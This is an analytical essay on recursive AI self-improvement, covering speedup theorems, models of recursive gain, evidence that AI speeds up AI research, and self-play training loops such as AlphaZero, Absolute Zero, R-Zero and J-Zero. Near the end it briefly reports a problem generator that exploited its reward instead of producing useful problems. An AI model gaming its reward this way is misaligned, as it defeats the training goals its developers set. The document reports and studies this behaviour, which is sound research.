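Blum constructed the problem to have no fastest program. He defined it by going through a list of all programs and, whenever one of them would answer too quickly, making the correct answer the opposite of that program's answer. A program that solves the problem has to keep checking which programs need contradicting. It can save time by skipping the first thousand if it has a table recording which of those are ever contradicted and when. A program with a longer table can skip more of these checks and run faster.

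A correct table exists for every length, but no program can produce all of them, because none can tell in general whether a given program will ever need contradicting. In 1971 Blum proved more generally that, for any computable function, no procedure can turn every program that computes it into one that is substantially faster on all but finitely many inputs. A self-improving program therefore can't use the speedup theorem to find faster versions of itself, and for ordinary tasks the theorem doesn't guarantee that such versions exist. For example, sorting n items by comparing them requires on the order of n log n steps, which several known methods already achieve.

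### Sunehag's criterion for recursive gain

Sunehag gives a test for whether a program has become better at improving itself, which is different from performing better. A program shows positive recursive gain if the successor it helps to build needs less work than it did for a comparable improvement, or gets a bigger improvement from the same amount of work and information.

A "comparable" improvement is measured against the version that makes it. Suppose a program raises its score from 50 to 60 and the target is 70. Its successor starts closer to the target, so it may reach 70 with less work than the original program would have needed, even if going from 60 to 70 is harder than going from 50 to 60. The fair comparison is between the work needed for each of those ten-point gains. The self-compiling compiler fails this test because C₂ can't improve on itself at all.

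Sunehag derives a limit on recursive gains when the size of the improvement and the available information are fixed. If the first program needs w steps to make the improvement, there can be at most w − 1 recursive gains, because each gain lowers the minimum number of steps, which is always a whole number and never less than 1.

A program that needs 10¹⁸ steps could be improved almost 10¹⁸ times if each improvement saved only one step, which is no practical limit. If each improvement halved the number of steps, there would be room for only 59. Making all 59 would take less than twice as many steps as making the first, so progress would look explosive and then stop. To continue, the program would have to make larger improvements or use more information.

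In Sunehag's modest example of recursive gain, a program has to find 0000 in a catalogue that lists all 16 four-bit words in an arbitrary order. It divides the list by the first bit, then divides the group that begins with 0 by the second bit, and continues until only 0000 is left. It keeps the groups it sets aside, so when it later looks for 1000, it can start with the eight words that begin with 1. Its third and fourth searches are for 1100 and 1110.

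Each search improves the program by the same amount, making two more words quick to find. The four rounds take 735, 598, 525 and 484 instructions. To confirm the cause, Sunehag undoes the first division made in a round and finds that the next round then takes as many instructions as the one before. The program meets the criterion three times in a row and then has no more requests to process. A simple program can therefore show genuine recursive gain even if its improvements soon run out.

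A system can also speed up without meeting the criterion. Sunehag counts human effort and machine computation separately. If one improvement takes 100 hours of human work and the next takes 20 hours but a hundred times as much computation, progress may be five times faster, provided people were the bottleneck. Whether the second improvement took less work overall depends on how much computation counts as an hour of human work.

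### Gain, hardness and delay

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models an entire research effort, including its people and computers. Capability, x, is on a logarithmic scale and rises by 1 when the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls by a factor of about 2.7. Burtsev then examines how a small rise in x affects later research.

The recursive gain, a, is the resulting percentage increase in research productivity for each hundredth added to x, if researchers could use all of the improvement. Only a fraction χ of the increase survives testing, training and integration into the next system. Meanwhile the easier discoveries run out, which lowers productivity by σ percent for the same rise in x. Burtsev calls σ the hardness and combines the three terms into

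R = χa/σ.

Suppose adding 0.01 to x could make research 4% more productive, half of this gain survives, and the remaining problems reduce productivity by 1%. Then R is 2. If the problems reduce productivity by 4%, R is 0.5. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1.

This threshold is closely related to the exponent p. If a, χ and σ are constant and there is no delay, then the efficiency I = eˣ grows at a rate proportional to

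I^(1 + χa − σ).

R is above 1 exactly when this exponent is above 1. Because x is logarithmic, costs fall exponentially even when x improves at a steady rate, so progress can be extremely fast without being self-amplifying in Burtsev's sense. In the simplest version of the model, more money or more researchers would speed up progress without changing R, because they multiply the feedback and the hardness effect by the same factor.

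The delay, τ, is the time before an improvement leads to better research. It doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast improvements can compound. However fast the research is, a lead can't grow by more than a factor of R in each period of length τ. With R = 1.2 and a delay of six months, a lead takes at least 1.9 years to double. Delayed neutrons similarly limited how fast the reaction in Fermi's reactor could grow.

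Burtsev then supposes that each approach to AI has a limit, X, and that hardness rises in proportion to 1/(X − x). As x approaches X, R falls towards zero, so any period of amplification ends. A new approach can raise X and start another such period. In the simulations, X is 1, the delay is six months, and χ rises from 0.5 towards 1. The rows of this table differ only in the recursive gain.

| Recursive gain a | Highest R | Years to x = 0.5 | Years to x = 0.8 |
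|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

With a gain of 0.5, improvements never amplify themselves, but the feedback still brings the second milestone forward by 22 years. With a gain of 3, R is above 1 only briefly, and the same milestone arrives in about a quarter of the original time. Burtsev chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour, and no data yet determine the gain or the hardness, so these results are not forecasts.

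The model also separates the two parts of Yudkowsky's original claim, that growth would be explosive and that it would be local. Suppose that each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither would amplify its own improvements if it worked alone, but together they have an R of 1.1, so whether the system is above the threshold of 1 depends on whether it is defined as one laboratory or both. Growth could then be explosive without being local, and Hanson could be right that no single AI will pull far ahead but wrong that change will be gradual.

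### AI systems that speed up AI research

The clearest case of an AI system helping to develop the models it is built on is Google's AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models and has helped to make their successors cheaper to train. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made an important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. It had also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

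These results show that the loop exists, but not how strong it is. If the only effect is that the next round takes 1% less time, the feedback adds about 1% of 1%, for a total gain of 1.01%. For gains to compound, the next version of AlphaEvolve would have to be better at finding such savings, and a saving in training time doesn't show that it is.

Even if AI systems became excellent researchers, they might run short of computing power for their experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, a laboratory's research labour might grow a hundredfold while its computing power stays the same. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes with equal weight, its output grows about fiftyfold. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both and the laboratory started with a balanced supply, its output doesn't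 grow at all.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour in 2025, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two inputs came out as substitutes. Their other model accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing power as the best models grow. In that model the inputs came out as complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on the model, about whether AI labour alone could keep accelerating progress. The data also come from a period when people still did nearly all the research.

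METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is more direct. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI help with the research. This is strong evidence that AI accelerates AI development. But the pace could now stay at twice the old level, or it could double again with each new generation of models. As Burtsev points out, neither fast progress alone nor a steady doubling of time horizons shows which will happen.

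Progress also depends on how much work each improvement takes. Sunehag cites a report from the code-hosting company GitHub of 7.38 billion code contributions in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. If AI systems speed up research mainly by doing much more of it, each improvement may require more total work than the last. Progress would then keep accelerating only while the supply of computation grew quickly enough to support that work.

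Some parts of AI research have also proved harder to automate. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so their results don't show whether the ability to invent one is improving. The test covers a single method and doesn't measure how much the same models help with writing code or running experiments.

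Both findings make sense if AI speeds up some research tasks much more than others. Suppose models do half of the work almost instantly and people need as long as before for the other half. Research then goes about twice as fast, and making the models even quicker adds almost nothing. For the pace to double again, later models would have to take over half of what people still do, which may well include inventing new training methods.

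## Whether learning systems meet the assumptions of the proofs

The pessimistic theorems hold only under exact conditions, so whether they limit a real learning system depends on which of those conditions it meets. For example, a laboratory in which AI systems did all the research would still not be a closed system in the strict sense, because it would keep collecting data.

### What "closed" rules out

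People call a system closed when it lacks input, randomness, an outside evaluator, outside data, extra hardware or human involvement. Each proof rules out different items on this list. The logarithmic bound on a closed program's successors assumes that the program receives no input or random bits after it starts. Levin's inequalities allow random bits, because these are unlikely to give a program information about a particular outside fact. The argument that a model trained on its own output merely copies itself assumes that no outside evaluator determines what counts as better.

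Fixed hardware also rules out endless improvement. A deterministic program with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ possible states, and once it repeats a state it loops forever. But a single kilobyte already allows about 10²⁴⁰⁸ states, so this limit doesn't matter in practice. A faster processor only lets the program reach later generations sooner, without changing any of the bounds on information.

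None of the theorems depends on people being absent, although Chen and colleagues use "closed" for loops without human review. A closed program stays closed if a person watches it without intervening. Zenil and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from isolation, since an autonomous program can still learn from the world.

### Moving the system boundary

An open system becomes closed if we count its inputs as part of it. This means including the source file that the optimiser reads, or a learning system's training data, its sensors and whatever they measure. At the extreme, the system is the whole universe, which as far as anyone knows receives nothing from outside.

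If a program could compute the universe's history, the logarithmic bound would apply to the universe. *Complexity and Intelligence* treats the universe as a closed system that a program could compute, and includes every quantum branch so that the program doesn't have to specify random outcomes. Life, science and computers all developed within this system, while its Kolmogorov complexity hardly rose above that of the laws of physics. The bound is therefore compatible with every improvement anyone has observed.

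For example, suppose a program with a complexity of eight million bits studies unrelated data with a complexity of ten billion bits. Together they form a closed system, whose complexity can't rise much above 10.008 billion bits. The program alone can still grow from eight million bits to more than ten billion by copying the data. The theorem remains true when the boundary is widened to include the data, but the limit then applies to the program plus everything it could learn from. Anyone who uses the bound to argue that a program can't improve has to draw the boundary around the program alone and show that nothing enters from outside.

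The boundary can also enclose only part of a program. The same essay describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the highest-scoring one. The program as a whole is closed, and the winner's complexity exceeds that of the program's rules by at most a constant. But each organism is an open system, because it meets competitors and conditions that it didn't produce.

### What a verdict adds

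Zenil and colleagues count a proof checker or the rules of Go as an outside standard even when the program's text includes them. Measured by Kolmogorov complexity, such a standard adds at most as much information as the length of its shortest description, plus a constant.

Suppose a program writes a million candidate proofs and a checker accepts or rejects each one. The verdicts carry at most about a million bits of information. If the checker accepts a random 1% of the candidates, they carry an average of only 0.08 bits each, or about 81,000 bits in all. If the checker is a program of 20,000 bits, the verdicts add at most about 20,000 bits to what the first program already has, because it could compute them all from the candidates and the checker. A trillion verdicts would hardly add more, and if the program contained the checker from the start, the verdicts would add almost nothing.

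A laboratory measurement can supply both a standard and new information. Suppose a laboratory measures the melting points of a million new alloys to the nearest degree, within a range of 1,024 degrees. Each result carries up to 10 bits, so together they carry up to ten million bits. If a 1,000-bit formula gives every melting point from the alloy's composition, the results add only about 1,000 bits, but a program that didn't know the formula might still have needed the measurements to find it. If the last digits of each reading are noise, they raise the Kolmogorov complexity of the record but give the program no information about the alloys.

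Even pass-or-fail experiments can supply information much faster than the logarithmic bound allows. A program that learns one unpredictable result per generation can gain 50 bits in 50 generations, while a closed program needs about a trillion.

Many experiments at an AI laboratory are computations rather than physical measurements. The code, data and random seed determine the result of a training run, apart from small hardware effects, so the result adds almost no Kolmogorov complexity to them. The laboratory still has to do the run because nobody knows a quicker way to find the result. New information comes from users' requests, human ratings, recent text and physical measurements.

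### Four systems compared with the theorems

The table shows whether each system meets the assumption behind each result, and whether the resulting limit matters in practice. The Go program and the language model use pseudo-random generators, and the language model is already pretrained when it starts.

| Result and its assumption | Self-compiling compiler | Self-play at Go | Language model training on its own tasks | AI laboratory running experiments |
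|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic bound: no input or random bits | Holds, but the gain is in speed | Holds, but the rules are enough for strong play | Holds if any checker counts as inside; limits new facts more than skills | Fails, because data and people add bits |
| Levin's inequalities: no outside evidence about the target | Holds, but the compiler needs no outside facts | Holds, but the rules determine the best moves | Holds, and matters for facts missing from pretraining | Fails for whatever the laboratory measures |
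| Legg's theorem: the successor must learn every sequence up to some complexity | Fails; a compiler doesn't predict sequences | Fails; one game is enough | Fails; most sequences are of no interest | Fails; most sequences are of no interest |
| Rice's and Löb's theorems: the system must decide or prove in general that successors are good | Holds only for a perfect optimiser; a real one skips code it can't analyse | Fails; test games are enough | Fails; tests with a time limit are enough | Fails; tests on samples are enough, though they miss some faults |
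| P ≠ NP, if true: the task needs exact answers in the worst case | Holds for the best possible code, but good code is enough | Fails; strong play is enough | Fails, though hard tasks leave few correct attempts to learn from | Holds for some design problems, but approximate answers often suffice |
| No-free-lunch theorems: all problems are equally likely | Fails; real programs share patterns such as loops | Fails; the rules never change | Fails; pretraining favours patterns in human text | Fails, though skills may not carry over to unfamiliar problems |
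| Self-imitation: training only reproduces current output | Fails; the compiler doesn't train | Fails; the result of each game guides training | Partly holds if the model's own votes set the standard, and gains may stop early | Fails; tests and measurements guide training |

Neither the compiler nor the Go program receives outside information, but the compiler reaches a fixed point after two rounds while the Go program can progress from random moves to superhuman play. A lack of outside information therefore can't explain why the compiler stops. It stops because compilation preserves behaviour, whereas training changes which moves the Go program plays and uses the results of its games to favour some changes over others.

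Most of the proofs' assumptions do not hold for the AI laboratory, so METR's estimate of a doubled pace of improvement at Anthropic is not evidence about closed programs. The failure of those assumptions also does not imply that the laboratory's progress will continue, because its experiments still require time and computing power.

Language models are the hardest case to judge. Their training can meet the conditions for closure almost as well as a Go program's can, but their tasks rarely have a standard as exact as the rules of Go.

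### Self-play from the rules alone

AlphaZero is still the clearest success of a nearly closed system. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave it only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Starting from random play, it reached a superhuman level at each game within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program.

AlphaZero's neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search looks ahead through the positions the network rates highly and usually picks a better move than the network would alone. The network then trains to choose the search's moves and predict the actual winners, and as it improves, later searches become stronger.

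Go suits this method unusually well because the program can simulate the game exactly, the rules always determine a winner, and a copy of the program is always available as an opponent of the right strength. A language model has no comparably definite way to check an essay, but it can check a computer program by running it.

### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to train language models, each on tasks that it proposed itself. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or write a program that fits several examples.

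The right answers come from running each proposed program in Python and recording the output, not from the model. The system rejects programs that fail, use risky packages or give different outputs on two runs. The proposer's reward is zero for a task that the solver always or never gets right, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate, which encourages tasks that are difficult but possible. For example, a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875.

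The researchers supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and noted that the model could have started without it. Training raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on standard tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4. The final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size, which had trained on problems people had collected.

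"Zero data" describes only this last stage of training. The starting model could already write Python and had learned a good deal of mathematics from human text. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though the model trained only on programming tasks. The most likely explanation is that practice at careful step-by-step work helped the model use mathematics it had already learned.

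The results for different model sizes fit this explanation. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps. Llama 3.1, a model from another family that started with much lower scores, gained only 3.2 points.

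When Zhao and colleagues trained their general seven-billion-parameter model only to solve tasks, and not to propose them, its final score was only 1.4 points lower. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to solve checked problems, and much less from learning to propose better ones.

### R-Zero

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fully closed system by removing the code executor. It uses two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The system treats the Solver's most common answer as correct, without checking it against any outside source.

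If a fraction p of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

1 − 2 × |p − ½|,

less a penalty for repetitive questions. A five-to-five split earns 1, while nine matching answers out of ten earn only 0.2. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agree.

In *R-Zero*, an eight-billion-parameter model's average score in mathematics rose from 49.2 to 54.7 over three rounds. The project page gives scores of 53.4, 53.8 and 54.7 after the three rounds, so about three quarters of the gain came in the first. A Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger reached 51.9, a gain about half as large.

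The labels got worse as the questions got harder. For a four-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues compared the majority answers with those of GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. Agreement fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. The reward makes this decline likely because it favours questions on which the Solver's answers differ, and a majority vote is least reliable on those. Absolute Zero avoids the problem because Python's answer stays correct however difficult the task is.

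R-Zero's gains did not last. The four-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model started to decline after the first. *R-Diverse* (2026) ran R-Zero for longer and found that the four-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. Its score before this training was about 42.6, so the last two rounds removed nearly the whole gain.

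Wrong labels can't be the only cause of the decline. In a separate check using Google's Gemini, the smallest model's labels were still 71% correct when it began to decline, while the four-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models also lost diversity, as in model collapse. When one model filled both roles, its labels were less accurate from the start and its score peaked after a single round.

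These results fit the view that improvement needs an outside standard, but they don't show that a code executor is better in the short run. When Huang and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model with each method, R-Zero scored 49.9 in mathematics and Absolute Zero scored 46.4, though R-Zero had the advantage of practising mathematics directly. R-Zero's majority vote was good enough for early gains, and its weakness appeared only when training continued.

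### What made the gains last longer

Several later systems improve on R-Zero by using some outside information. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) gives the Challenger a few human-labelled examples to guide its questions and mixes human examples into the Solver's training. An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 3.0 points higher than R-Zero. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model trains without human-written questions or answers but can use a search engine, so it still has access to outside data.

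*R-Diverse* instead tries to keep the questions from becoming too similar. Its four-billion-parameter model improved through all five rounds and reached a score of 52.6 in mathematics. R-Zero's collapse after three rounds was therefore partly due to its design, and a closed loop does not have to fail that early. Five rounds are too few to show whether R-Diverse would eventually level off.

The longest run of improvement comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), which adds a judge that also learns. The judge scores the Solver's answers, so the system can also train on open-ended tasks such as creative writing. If the judge never changes, the Solver eventually improves until the judge can't distinguish its better answers from its worse ones. Zenil and colleagues consider this the hard case for open-ended self-improvement, because the evaluator has to improve too.

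To keep the judge from reinforcing its own mistakes, Chu and colleagues train it on pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In some pairs, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer well. In others, the system splits a task into parts, solves each part and combines the results, and the combined answer counts as better than the Solver's single attempt. This second method resembles AlphaZero's search, which also uses extra computation to find a better move than the network's first choice.

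The assumption about combined answers was wrong at first. Claude Opus 4.8, as an outside referee, preferred the combined answer in only 21% of comparisons in the first round. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%. Splitting a task helped only after the Solver became good enough at solving the parts.

J-Zero's four-billion-parameter model kept improving through round ten, where the experiments ended. Its average score rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked after two rounds. With a frozen judge, J-Zero matched the full version for about three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 points lower on open-ended ones.

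The system was much less closed than its name implies. Its judge was an off-the-shelf reward model with eight billion parameters, twice as many as the Solver, and had been trained on a large set of preference data before the first round. With the judge frozen, the system achieved about 80% of the full gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The remaining gain is better evidence of what a loop can add by improving its own judge, although the open-ended tests are graded by other language models, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the judge.

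The researchers also stopped training when a system's benchmark scores began to fall and kept the version from just before the decline. Choosing one of ten versions adds at most 3.3 bits of information, but it relies on an outside evaluation, and without that a system would have no obvious basis for deciding when to stop. This choice raised R-Zero's gain from almost zero to several points.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) concludes that once a model has nothing more to learn from its generated tasks, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which a model learns to copy its own answers. It also cites a study that traced the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator that exploited its reward instead of producing useful problems.

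### Whether a closed loop only amplifies existing ability

Part of MetaRSI-v1, a system by Tan and colleagues, turns a model's own attempts into training examples. The model writes a question and an answer, then solves the question again without seeing that answer, and the system keeps only examples where the two answers agree. Tan and colleagues argue that this process "presses out capability the model already holds" and can't reach abilities that never appear in the attempts. Their claim covers only this part of the system, since other parts can add tools or change the model in other ways.

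The agreement test shows why they expect a limit. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that both give a particular answer is the square of that answer's probability. Keeping only matching answers therefore sharpens the model exactly as sampling at a temperature of one half does. If the model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer the other 40%, the wrong answer makes up 69% of the accepted answers.

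Most of the language-model results match the claim's predictions. Models that start with more ability gain more, R-Zero makes most of its improvement in the first round, and programming practice improves performance on mathematics that the model had probably already learned. None of these systems was shown to have gained information about an outside fact that was missing from its starting models and tools, and Levin's inequalities rule out such a gain except by chance.

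AlphaZero is a counterexample if "already holds" means that the program sometimes shows the ability, because its network starts with random weights and never plays a strong game of Go before training. The rules of the game imply everything that AlphaZero later learns, but if that counts as already holding the ability, the claim no longer limits what training can achieve.

Even if each round only reinforces what already appears in the model's current attempts, many rounds can teach it much more, because each round changes the attempts that the next round learns from. Suppose a model gets each step of a proof right 10% of the time. It completes a three-step proof once in 1,000 attempts and a six-step proof once in a million. If a checker lets it learn from the three-step proofs until it gets 90% of steps right, it will complete six-step proofs 53% of the time. This improvement depends on the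 checker being reliable and on the skill carrying over to longer proofs.

Average benchmark scores can't show whether language models have made this kind of progress. A score can rise because a model's chance of solving a problem went from 5% to 20%, or because the model started to solve problems that were previously out of reach. A better test would give the starting model thousands of attempts at each problem. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 460 attempts. If it never solves a problem in 10,000 attempts, but its successor solves that problem regularly after closed training, that would be good evidence that the loop had done more than make existing answers more likely.
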